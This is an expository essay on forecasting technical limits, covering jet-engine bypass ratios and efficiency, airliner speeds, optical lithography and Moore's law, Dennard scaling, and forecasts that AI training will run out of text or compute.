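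### Why engines grew large fans

Early turbojets flew fast but wasted fuel because they had low propulsive efficiency, which is the share of the engine's mechanical power that goes into moving the aircraft.

An engine that takes in a mass of air m each second at flight speed V and throws it out at jet speed J (both measured relative to the aircraft) gives a thrust of m(J − V). The useful power is thrust times flight speed, or m(J − V)V. The power spent on the air is the kinetic energy it gains, ½m(J² − V²). Dividing the first by the second gives:

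propulsive efficiency = 2 / (1 + jet speed/flight speed)

A slower jet is therefore more efficient, but it gives less thrust per pound of air, so the engine must move more air to produce the same thrust.

| Jet speed ÷ flight speed | Propulsive efficiency | Air needed for the same thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 57% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 3 |
| 1.2 | 91% | 7.5 |
| 1.1 | 95% | 15 |

Tripling the airflow at the top of the table gains 23 percentage points, while doubling it at the bottom gains only four. In this case, diminishing returns do come with a ceiling of 100%, which no engine can reach because a jet at exactly flight speed gives no thrust.

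The formula also explains Buckingham's conclusion. A jet that leaves the engine at 1,250 miles an hour has a propulsive efficiency of 33% when the aircraft flies at 250 miles an hour and 57% at 500.

A turbofan moves more air by using a large fan in front of the engine's core (the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine). Most of the fan's air goes around the core. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it, so an engine that sends 80% of its air around the core has a ratio of 4, and one that sends 90% has a ratio of 9.

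Most engineers in the early 1950s thought the bypass ratio had to stay low. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Jet Age in Review* (1997), initial studies put the best value at about 1.5. Engineers reasonably worried that a bigger fan would be hard to build and would need a bigger casing (the nacelle), whose drag might cancel the fuel savings. Pratt & Whitney partly answered these concerns by adding a modest fan to its J57 turbojet, which cut the B-52 bomber's fuel consumption per pound of thrust by 19%.

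Ernest "Cliff" Simpson, an engineer at the US Air Force's engine laboratory in Ohio, thought the bypass ratio could go far higher. Despite widespread scepticism, he pushed through paper studies and then a small-scale test at a ratio of 12. A small core must burn hundreds of degrees hotter to drive such a large fan, so the laboratory's engineers developed better ways to cool the turbine. General Electric's TF39, the high-bypass engine of the C-5 transport, could run 600 degrees above the temperature at which its turbine would ordinarily have melted. According to an Air Force history, such engines used up to 30% less fuel than low-bypass ones. Civilian versions powered the first wide-body airliners.

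The low estimate may have been about right for the turbines of 1950. It failed because it was based on a fixed turbine temperature, and turbine temperatures were about to rise. Simpson and Sawyer, the naval officers who had been right about gas turbines at sea, made a similar mistake the same year. They expected every naval gas turbine to use liquid cooling by 1960 and did not think air cooling had a very bright future. The TF39 used air cooling, and so does its descendant, the LM2500, which now powers hundreds of warships.

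Since then, designers have raised the bypass ratio in some engines and lowered it in others. General Electric increased the airflow through the GE90's core to get more thrust, which lowered the engine's bypass ratio at cruise from 8.4 to 7.1. Pratt & Whitney tested a demonstrator with a ratio of 12 in 1992, using gears to let the fan turn more slowly than the turbine. It has since sold airlines geared engines with about that ratio.

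### How much room is left

Propulsive efficiency is only half of the account. An engine first turns the energy in its fuel into mechanical power, and the share it captures is its thermal efficiency. Multiplying the two gives the overall efficiency:

overall efficiency = thermal efficiency × propulsive efficiency

The National Academies' *Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines* (2016) puts the best airliner engines at up to 55% thermal efficiency and well over 70% propulsive efficiency, or about 40% overall. The first aircraft gas turbines reached about 10%. (The report dates these to the late 1940s, which is some years too late.) It projects further improvement of about 7% a decade for several decades, given enough investment, and estimates that engines could eventually be at least 30% better than the best of 2016.

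These gains are relative, so a 30% improvement on 40% efficiency gives an overall efficiency of about 52%. At 7% a decade, reaching that ceiling would take nearly forty years, so it is close enough to matter but leaves room for a whole career of useful work.

The same figures also show a slowdown, and in this sense people who call the jet engine a mature technology are right. The rise from 10% to nearly 40% over about seven decades averages a relative gain of a little over 20% a decade, roughly three times the rate the National Academies now expects. In percentage points, the slowdown is milder, from about four points a decade to about three.

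The National Research Council's *Technology Preparedness and Insertion* (2007) reports that many people outside the field believe turbine engines have reached "a natural limit", and rejects this outright. Its evidence is that engines had closed only 38% of the gap in fuel efficiency between the jets of the 1940s and the theoretical limit. That argument is weak on its own, because the theoretical limit assumes ideal conditions that no real engine will meet. The 2016 report is more useful because it also estimates a practical limit. It puts the ideal thermal efficiency at somewhat above 80%, but the practical limit, after allowing for weight, safety and cost, at 65 to 70%.

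Specialists who saw plenty of room for improvement tended to overestimate how fast they would use it. In 1987 the US government began the Integrated High Performance Turbine Engine Technology programme (IHPTET), which set out to double the capability of military engines by about 2000. It ended in 2005. The National Research Council's *Air-Breathing Propulsion* (2006) lists the goals and results for its turbojets and turbofans:

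| Measure | Final goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | +100% | +70% |
| Combustor inlet temperature | +400°F | +60°F |
| Production cost | −35% | −32% |
| Maintenance cost | −35% | −31% |

A 70% gain in thrust per pound of engine suggests that the technology had not reached its natural limit. The earliest turbojets produced about 1.5 pounds of thrust per pound of weight, and a later survey in Air & Space Forces Magazine put most engines of its time at a little under 6, so engines had already improved a great deal before IHPTET began.

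The temperature result looks much more like a real limit. Combustor inlet temperature, the temperature of the air as it leaves the compressor, rises with compression, and higher compression is one of the main ways to improve thermal efficiency. The programme missed even its first-phase goal of a 100°F increase. Engineers showed by analysis that a 200°F increase was possible but never demonstrated it in an engine.

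The National Research Council says that funding was too low to demonstrate all the goals, this one in particular, and that the programme had not advanced materials far enough. More money might have bought better materials. The programme never ran at full funding, so we can't determine from the 60°F figure how much of the shortfall was due to materials and how much to budgets.

Budgets then fell further. The 2006 report puts total US government spending on gas-turbine technology at about $100 million a year, down from about $300 million. It expected engineers to demonstrate new technology in complete systems every five to seven years, where they had previously done so every two or three. (The report was also arguing for more money, so it had reason to stress both the room left and the harm done by cuts.)

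The 2006 report forecast that large gas turbines would gain another 15% in fuel efficiency by the end of 2020. Unlike most such forecasts, it gives a measure and a date, but it doesn't name a baseline engine. Compared with the best engine of 2006, the actual gain was probably less than 15%. The report called General Electric's GE90-115B the most advanced commercial engine, and the company advertises its successor, the GE9X, as about 10% more efficient. Regulators certified the GE9X in September 2020, but no airline was flying it by the end of that year. A gain of 7% a decade would also come to about 10% over fourteen years.

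The forecast was more accurate when measured against the engines that airlines were replacing. Makers of the new engines for smaller airliners, which entered service in 2016, claimed savings of about 15%, but the older engines were of much earlier design. A fair verdict is that the forecast narrowly missed. The same report called a 25% gain achievable under IHPTET's successor programme, which was due to end in 2017, and no engine in service came close to that.

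The insiders correctly predicted that improvement would continue, contrary to outsiders who expected it to stop. But a sceptic who said in 2006 that the insiders' numbers were too high would also have been right.

### Airliners that stopped getting faster

Sceptics of further gains in airliner speed have an excellent record. Airliners went from under 200 miles an hour in the early 1930s to well over 500 with the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958 and cruised at about 80% of the speed of sound. Extending that trend implied supersonic travel within a decade or two, which many people expected. In the 1960s US officials predicted a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990.

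An S-curve fitted to airliner speeds in the mid-1960s would have put the ceiling in about the right place, which such fits usually fail to do. Today a Boeing 787 cruises at about 85% of the speed of sound and an Airbus A320 at about 78%. Convair's 990 could fly faster than both in 1962, but the company sold only 37. The Concorde was supersonic, but airlines flew only 14, from 1976 to 2003, and Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned rival in 1971.

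The engines were not to blame. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde's engines turned about 40% of the energy in their fuel into useful work, as much as the best turbofans of 2016. The obstacle was drag:

fuel burned per mile ∝ weight / (lift-to-drag ratio × overall efficiency)

An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio is the number of pounds it can hold up for each pound of drag its engines have to overcome. The ratio was about 7 for Concorde at cruising speed and is about 17 for a Boeing 747. With equally efficient engines, Concorde would therefore burn about 2.4 times as much fuel per mile as a 747 for each ton of aircraft, and it carried only about 100 passengers. Supersonic aircraft also make a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which closed off many routes that might have been profitable. In June 2025 the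 president ordered regulators to lift the ban, but lifting it would not reduce the drag.

Even a modest gain in speed has been hard to sell. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and Boeing dropped it the next year and designed the slower 787 instead.

This was a limit on the speed at which an airline could make money, and it has held for about sixty years. It was not an absolute limit, since Concorde exceeded it on every flight. Forecasters who relied on the trend in speed missed the limit because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and no chart of past speeds below that point would have shown this.

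Since about 1970, new airliners have needed roughly 1% less fuel each year for the same work, counting improvements to wings and bodies as well as engines. That is slow by the standards of the 1950s, but it adds up to a saving of about 40% over fifty years. People who predicted slow, steady savings rather than another revolution have been right for decades. Tickets have become cheaper, but transatlantic flights have not become faster since Concorde retired.

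### The duct around the fan

The current dispute is about whether the turbofan is near its limit. Raising propulsive efficiency from 91% to 95% takes twice the airflow, which requires a much larger fan, duct and nacelle. At some size, the added weight and drag cancel the gain. Engineers raised this objection in the 1950s at a bypass ratio of 1.5, and it has returned at ratios of 12 and above.

One way around it is to remove the duct. An open fan, or open rotor, has large blades that turn in the open air like a propeller and move far more air than a ducted fan could. CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran, announced such an engine in 2021. CFM aims for the engine to use 20% less fuel than current engines and to enter service in the mid-2030s. Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce have focused on larger ducted fans with gearboxes.

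The propeller's speed limit depended on the shape of the blades, so it doesn't rule out the open fan, even though airliners cruise far faster than the aircraft of 1939. Thin, swept-back blades stay efficient closer to the speed of sound. General Electric flew an engine with such blades on two airliner types in the 1980s. The fuel savings were good, but airlines lost interest when oil prices fell.

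The 2016 National Academies committee knew that open rotors had flown, but still advised against making them a high priority for cutting airliners' carbon emissions. It cited noise, mechanical complexity and the safety of installing the engine. In a conventional engine, the duct's lining absorbs much of the fan noise, and its casing can catch a blade that breaks off. An open rotor has no duct, so the aircraft maker may have to strengthen the fuselage instead.

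The committee was advising on where to spend research money, and did not claim that open fans could never work. The 2007 report from the same institution had listed unducted fans among the technologies already shown to save fuel. If CFM's engine succeeds, the low priority will look like a mistake, but the committee's three reasons could all have been sound given what it knew.

The advertised 20% fuel saving is relative to the ducted engines of 2021, but airlines in 2035 will compare the open fan with the ducted engines available then. If ducted engines improve by 7% a decade, they will burn about 9% less fuel by 2035, and the open fan's advantage will shrink to about 12%. Any extra weight needed to protect the aircraft from a broken blade would reduce that advantage further.

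## Physical limits in chip-making

Many of the limits that experts have announced for computer chips depended on the designs in use at the time. The same was true of the propeller's speed limit, which engineers got past partly by changing the shape of the blades. The best-documented case in chip-making is optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. Engineers have been predicting its end since the 1970s.

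A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. To print a layer of the circuit, chip-makers coat a silicon disc (the wafer) with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist). A machine called an aligner shines light through a template (the mask), and a lens projects the pattern onto the resist. Chip-makers then strip away the exposed resist and use the rest as a stencil for the next step. They put a lot of effort into shrinking these patterns because smaller transistors are faster and cheaper and use less power.

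The resolution formula gives the smallest feature an aligner can print:

R = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

R is the width of that feature, so lower is better. The wavelength of the light is usually given in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else, including the resist, the mask and how well the factory controls the process.

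### The limit of 1977

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Rebecca Henderson, a management scholar at MIT, traced how the industry's predicted limits kept moving. She interviewed over a hundred people and collected data on every commercial aligner project from 1962 to 1986. She dates the first confident predictions to 1977. Aligners then used light of 436 nm, and experts took the numerical aperture to be at most about 0.167 and k1 to be about 1.0. With those values, the formula gives a limit of about 2,600 nm, or 2.6 microns.

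Experts expected shorter wavelengths to help somewhat, but doubted anyone could go much below 240 nm. That put the limit for optical printing at about 1.4 microns. They expected aligners using X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

They had a reason for ruling out bigger lenses. No wafer is perfectly flat, so an aligner needs some depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

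depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Here k2 is about 0.5. Doubling the numerical aperture halves R but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Chip-makers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times R. Setting the second formula equal to three times the first cancels out the wavelength and gives a numerical aperture of 0.5/3, or about 0.167. A lens with a larger numerical aperture would therefore have had too little depth of focus at any wavelength.

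This looks like a proof from physics. But Henderson found that it rested on three assumptions about equipment and customers, and all three failed:

- Most aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which are hard to build with a numerical aperture above 0.167. Aligners with glass lenses, which can go higher, appeared in 1978.
- Experts thought that lens-making was a mature science. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made lenses that would have been unthinkable five years before.
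- Chip-makers learned to work with less depth of focus. By 1994 the best of them needed a depth only about equal to R, which allowed numerical apertures of up to 0.50.

Better resists and tighter process control also brought k1 down to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Henderson thinks that engineers missed all this because years of small improvements to one design had taught them to treat what lenses, resists and customers could do at the time as a fixed limit.

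Her charts of feature size against time and against research effort look much like textbook S-curves, so anyone fitting a curve to them would have found the forecast convincing. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have described the limit as predictable from the formula.

By 1994 industry experts had moved the limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 microns and expected it to stop being used for the most advanced chips within three or four years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns, but added that "some of us" had said the same about one micron. Optical lithography went beyond both limits. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away.

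### What physics does forbid

*A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, gives physical limits for two of the formula's terms. The factor k1 cannot go below 1/4, and the numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever touches the wafer. At a wavelength of 193 nm, that index is about 1 for air and 1.44 for water, so chip-makers began putting water between the lens and the wafer.

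The table compares values from 1977 with those from the early 1990s and the best case for 193 nm light. The first column and the lens and k1 values in the second come from Henderson. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives a numerical aperture of 1.4 for modern optics.

| | 1977 | Early 1990s | Best case at 193 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 365 nm | 193 nm |
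| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| k1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| R | 2,600 nm | 580 nm | 34 nm |

From the first column to the last, R falls by a factor of 76. Better lenses and water account for a factor of 8.4, and k1 for a factor of 4. Shortening the wavelength, which the experts of 1977 thought was the only practical way forward, accounts for a factor of just 2.3.

A forecaster can know the true bound on k1 and still get the resolution limit wrong. According to Semiconductor Digest, Denis Buss of Texas Instruments told a lithography conference that the k1 limit of 0.25 meant a limit of 70 nm for 193 nm light. That figure implies a numerical aperture of 0.69 (0.25 × 193/70). Unlike the bound on k1, this aperture was a property of the lens rather than a physical limit, and chip-makers later doubled it.

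Chip-makers have since gone below 34 nm as well, without breaking the physical bound on a single exposure, by paying for extra exposures. R is half the distance from one line to the next in a single exposure. If a factory prints lines 80 nm apart, shifts the pattern by 40 nm and prints again, it gets lines 40 nm apart. By 2014, according to Markov, makers were using 193 nm light for the generation of chips called "14 nm", though such names no longer refer to the size of any particular feature. The closest lines in Intel's version are 42 nm apart, which corresponds to an R of 21 nm, almost seventy times smaller than the limit of 1.4 microns.

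### The replacements that had to wait

Companies spent heavily on alternatives to optical lithography because they expected it to reach its limits. By 1994 IBM alone had put over a billion dollars into X-ray lithography, according to Henderson. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, Pease (2005) recalls that several chip-makers started electron-beam and X-ray programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, which consumed "many millions of dollars" and failed to displace optical printing.

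Electron-beam and X-ray lithography did have better resolution than optical lithography. Researchers had drawn lines under 100 nm wide with an electron beam in 1960, and a 10 nm feature in 1963. But both technologies were notably slower than optical lithography. X-ray masks were also fragile and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger. The first X-ray aligners were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

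*Limits of Lithography* (2001) attributes the survival of optical printing largely to cost, because improving it was always cheaper than replacing it. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) puts the price of an aligner at $500,000 in 1980 and over $10 million in 2003. But the 1980 machine processed 40 four-inch wafers an hour, while the 2003 machine could process 90 wafers of 300 mm, so the area processed per hour also rose about twentyfold.

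Pease concluded that a new technology must be ten times better than the one it replaces. He therefore called it irrational to keep working on X-ray lithography at a wavelength of 13 nm, and saw no prospect of anything displacing optical printing in mainstream production within a decade. He was right about the decade but wrong about the 13 nm work, which chip-makers began using in volume around 2019 for their finest layers. The industry calls this extreme ultraviolet lithography and counts it as light. Pease counted it as X-rays, and by his definition one of the predicted replacements did arrive, about thirty years late.

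### Forecasts of the end of Moore's law

Chips have gained so many components mainly because their features have become smaller. In 1965 Moore noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year, to about 60, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. Intel's most advanced memory chip in 1975 had 32,000, so his prediction of a thousandfold rise over ten years was off by a factor of two.

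Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, then predicted a slowdown by breaking past growth into its sources. Sixteen years of annual doubling had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which together explained a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, mostly in using space that earlier designs had wasted.

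Moore saw no reason for the first two trends to stop. But the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space, and he doubted that cleverer design could yield more than another factor of four. He concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components per chip might double every two years instead of every year. Over ten years, that slowdown would reduce growth from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of 32.

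The slowdown came for the reason Moore gave, but it began at once, earlier than he had predicted. He later blamed the error on "too much information". He had predicted a later date because he knew about memory chips that Intel was about to launch, but stray radiation from the packaging corrupted their data, and Intel never sold them.

Sources differ on the accuracy of Moore's revised forecast, a doubling every two years. The Electrochemical Society Interface (2005) calls it "extremely accurate" for 1975 to 2001. The 2003 article in Semiconductor Digest gives a doubling time of about 18 months for the 1980s and early 1990s, and calls Moore too pessimistic. By either account, he was much closer than anyone who expected annual doubling to continue or growth to end.

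Moore also expected the finer lines to come from electron beams and X-rays, but they came from lenses and resists. This mistake did not make his forecast less accurate.

For decades, forecasts that chip progress would stop had a poor record. The Electrochemical Society Interface describes predictions of a "Moore's Wall" as a recurring theme since the mid-1970s, and says that pessimists typically relied on known facts and left no room for invention. Moore could never see more than a couple of generations ahead. In an interview quoted by Physics World, he said there always seemed to be a wall after that, but "those walls keep receding".

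Forecasts of a slower rate did better again after 2010. That year's update of the industry's joint roadmap predicted that transistor counts would double only every three years from the end of 2013, according to Wikipedia (2015). In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than two, so progress had slowed somewhat less than the roadmap predicted. Even this pace required a growing number of researchers. Markov reports that by 2014 the roadmap predicted that Moore's law would end in another 10 to 20 years, for economic as well as technical reasons. It is too early to judge that forecast.

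Whether these claims were right also depends on what Moore's law measures. Semiconductor Digest acknowledged in 2003 that transistors per chip had fallen well behind the historical pace, because there was no mass market for the largest memory chips that factories could make. It then redefined the law as a trend in density, which was still on course. A sceptic who had predicted slower growth in components per chip would have been right by Moore's own measure, but would probably have been told that the law still held.

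### What stopped in the mid-2000s

For decades, transistors used proportionately less power as they shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock frequency (the number of steps the chip takes per second). The table shows the effect of shrinking every length to 0.7 of its old value and raising the frequency to match.

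| Change per generation | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2.04 | × 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2.04 |

The middle column shows engineers getting twice as many transistors, each 43% faster, for no extra heat. But a transistor needs a certain voltage to switch on, and engineers could not keep lowering that threshold without current leaking through transistors that were meant to be off. The insulating layer that helps set the threshold was already only a few atoms thick. Once the voltage stopped falling, the right-hand column applied, and each generation would run twice as hot.

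Markov dates the breakdown to about 2004. That year Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor (one that takes four billion steps a second) because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry's roadmap had initially predicted 10 GHz for the "45 nm" generation, but when that generation arrived a few years later, its processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Extrapolating the trend had overestimated speeds by a factor of about three, and a sceptic would have been right.

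### Several slow processors instead of a fast one

Chip-makers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Suppose two cores each run at half the frequency of one fast core, and the lower frequency lets them run at 80% of its voltage. Together they use 2 × 0.5 × 0.8², or 64%, of its power. If the work divides perfectly between them, they get as much done as the fast core.

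Most work doesn't divide perfectly. If a share p of a task can run in parallel on N cores and the rest must run in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A task that is 95% parallel runs about 9 times faster on 16 cores, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. A task that is half parallel can at most double in speed. Calculations in which each step depends on the previous one therefore gained little from extra cores and have sped up much more slowly since 2004.

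Other tasks suit parallel chips well. A search engine can answer many queries at once, and a graphics chip can work on many parts of an image. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can also be split among many processors. This is one reason AI developers could keep adding compute long after clock speeds levelled off. In 2024 AMD was selling a processor with 192 cores, ten years after Markov noted that executives from Microsoft and IBM had recently declared the era of multicore processors over.

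### Telling the two kinds of bound apart

A physical limit follows from natural laws and a description of the task, so it applies to every design that does the task in that way. If a limit comes from current designs, its calculation also includes numbers measured on existing machines or taken from customers' habits. A forecaster can tell the two apart by checking whether a different machine could change any of the numbers in the calculation.

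| Claimed limit | Fixed by physics | Fixed only by designs of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 microns for optical printing | Form of the formula | Lens, k1, shortest usable wavelength, depth of focus required | Passed |
| 70 nm for 193 nm light | Lowest k1 | Lens | Passed |
| 34 nm for 193 nm light in water | Lowest k1, refractive index | Use of a single exposure | Held for one exposure |
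| Thinnest silicon dioxide insulation | Size of atoms | Choice of material | Held, so makers changed the material |
| Clock speed of about 4 GHz | Heat from switching | Silicon transistors, ordinary cooling | Roughly held |

Buss also warned in his talk that the industry would have to abandon silicon dioxide as an insulator within five years, because the layer was becoming too thin to work. Intel began selling chips with a different insulator in 2007. Unlike his claim about the lens, this warning was correct, but it was about replacing a material rather than an end to progress.

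Physical limits are useful for forecasting only when a technology is already close to them. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A 100-watt chip with a billion logic gates running at 3 GHz uses at least ten thousand times that much energy per gate in each clock cycle. If engineers halved the energy every two years, they would need about 27 years to reach the limit, so it is almost no help in forecasting the next decade. Markov cites even looser limits, calculated from the basic constants of physics, that would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 or 600 years. By contrast, the thickness of an insulating layer five atoms thick can be halved perhaps twice more.

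The speed of light also constrains chip design, because no signal can travel faster. At 5 GHz, light travels only 6 centimetres in one clock cycle. Signals in a chip's wires are much slower, and Markov notes that they can no longer cross a whole chip in that time. Designers can reduce the delay by shortening the wires or keeping related data close together.

The clock-speed row shows that design limits can last a long time. A 9 GHz processor is physically possible, and enthusiasts have run ordinary processors at about that speed by cooling them with liquid helium. But few customers would pay for that, just as few airlines would pay for Concorde. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, roughly 50% faster than the one Intel cancelled in 2004.

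## Forecasts that AI will run out of data, computing power or money

When single processors stopped getting much faster, AI developers could still buy more of them. Since about 2020, forecasters have asked how long developers can keep doing that, and whether there is enough text to train on and enough money to pay for it all. These are exhaustion arguments, like the one about the driver's petrol, except that use keeps growing. If use grows by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches the supply is:

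years left = ln(supply ÷ present use) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose people have published 400 trillion tokens of usable text, the largest training set of 2024 held 15 trillion, and training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. These are roughly the figures behind an estimate from Epoch AI. The supply is then about 27 times the size of that training set. Training sets would grow 27-fold in ln(27)/ln(2.4), or about 3.8, years, so developers would be using all the text by early 2028. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

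| Assumption | Years left |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.8 |
| Twice as much text | 4.5 |
| Ten times as much text | 6.4 |
| Training sets grow only 1.5-fold a year | 8.1 |

A forecaster can misjudge the supply by a factor of ten and still predict when it will run out to within three years. An error in the growth rate matters more, and developers can change that rate at any time. This kind of calculation is therefore good evidence that a rate of growth can't last, but it doesn't show what people will do instead.

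Hubbert's oil forecasts had the same strength and weakness. He got the date of the US peak right by reasoning that total production could not exceed the recoverable oil, which he put at 150 or 200 billion barrels. The lower figure implied a peak around 1965 and the higher one around 1970, so a third more oil delayed the peak by only five years. But he had counted only the oil that companies could recover with the methods he knew. Output fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008. Drillers then learned to get oil out of shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock, and by 2024 output exceeded 13 million barrels a day.

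Developers can reuse text, unlike oil, because training a model on a book doesn't destroy the book. They "run out" only in the sense that they can't find enough new text to make the next training set bigger.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the supply of high-quality text was between 4.6 and 17 trillion words, with a central figure of 9 trillion. This category included books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, computer code and carefully filtered web pages. The largest training set of the time held about 2 trillion words. The supply was growing by 4 or 5% a year, while training sets were growing by more than 50%.

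The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" projected the future use of training text in two ways. One method extended the past growth of training sets. The other started from the computing power that developers were likely to have, and used the finding that the best size for a training set grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Both methods gave 2024 as the most likely year for use to exceed the supply of high-quality text, and neither 90% interval reached 2026. Ordinary web text would last until about 2032 by the first method and 2040 by the second. The date depends little on the size of the supply. Estimates of the supply of ordinary text ranged over a factor of a thousand, yet the first method's 90% interval for the date ran only from 2028 to 2039.

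Training datasets outgrew the estimated supply of high-quality text roughly when forecast. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so that is some 11 trillion words, more than the central estimate of all high-quality text. A year later the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words, well above the upper estimate.

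Most of the extra text came from material that had been classed as "low-quality". Developers became much better at filtering ordinary web pages, and models trained on the filtered text did well. The forecast had assumed a fixed supply, much as Hubbert had done with oil, but the supply depended on a judgement about which text was worth using.

In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues counted all public human text and moved the date when training sets would use it all up to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date would be a year or two earlier if developers "overtrain" by training a smaller model on more text than is efficient, so that it is cheaper to run afterwards. Training sets were still growing at the projected rate in 2025, from 15 trillion tokens to 36 trillion, a factor of 2.4. The leading American developers no longer publish the size of their training sets, so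 outsiders can't easily tell whether that growth has continued in 2026.

Private text wouldn't help much. The revision estimates that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of this text would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. Using it would also seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company owns all of it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the argument in December 2024. He told a conference of AI researchers that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet, and that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would end as people knew it. A month earlier, amid press reports of disappointing large models, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* had called him perhaps the most influential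 proponent of scaling, so people took notice. But Sutskever was predicting a change of method, and in the same talk he suggested what might come next, including training on text written by models and using more computing power when models answer questions.

### What developers used instead

The easiest response to a shortage of training text was to reuse it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model could go through its training text about four times and learn nearly as much as it would from the same amount of new text. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, using text four times would delay the shortage by a little over a year and a half.

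Developers also had models write training material, known as synthetic data. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to produce textbook passages, questions with answers, and code for Qwen3. A model trained on another model's mistakes can learn them, and experiments have shown that models get worse when each generation trains only on the output of the last. Synthetic data works best when something other than the model that wrote it can check it.

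In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. For a maths problem with a known answer, nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate. The supply of training material then depends mainly on the supply of problems and compute. OpenAI used this method for its o1 model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of it in January 2025. The method suits mathematics and programming much better than tasks like judging whether a novel is any good.

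Human text did become scarce in the sense that people now pay for it. News publishers charge AI developers for licences, and Anthropic bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Villalobos and colleagues had foreseen much of this. In 2022 they already wrote that they had significant reasons to doubt that their projections captured the future of AI progress, and in the revision they judged that developers would probably overcome the shortage. Anyone who cited their date as the date of a slowdown was drawing a conclusion that they had chosen not to draw.

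### The price of fewer errors

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) did a similar calculation for computing power. It used 1,058 papers on tasks such as recognising objects in photographs and translation to estimate how much computing power each reduction in error had taken.

They first argued from theory that an estimate's error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as much data. In the large networks they had in mind, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 × 4, or 16, times as much compute, which means that compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

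Real systems did much worse than this. On ImageNet, a test in which systems name the object in a photograph, Thompson and colleagues found that compute grew as roughly the ninth power of the factor by which the error rate fell when they counted the operations needed to run a network once, and as roughly the fourteenth power when they counted the hardware used for training. Cutting the error rate from 11.5%, the record at the time, to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, which would take about 1,800 times more compute by the first measure and 116,000 times more by the second. Their headline figure was 100,000 times more compute, at a cost of about $100 billion. An exponential curve fitted the same records about as well and gave a cost of $10 billion billion.

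Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that researchers would have to find far more efficient methods or progress would stall. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a popular version of the argument, projected that if recent trends continued, error might fall to 5% by 2025, but training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

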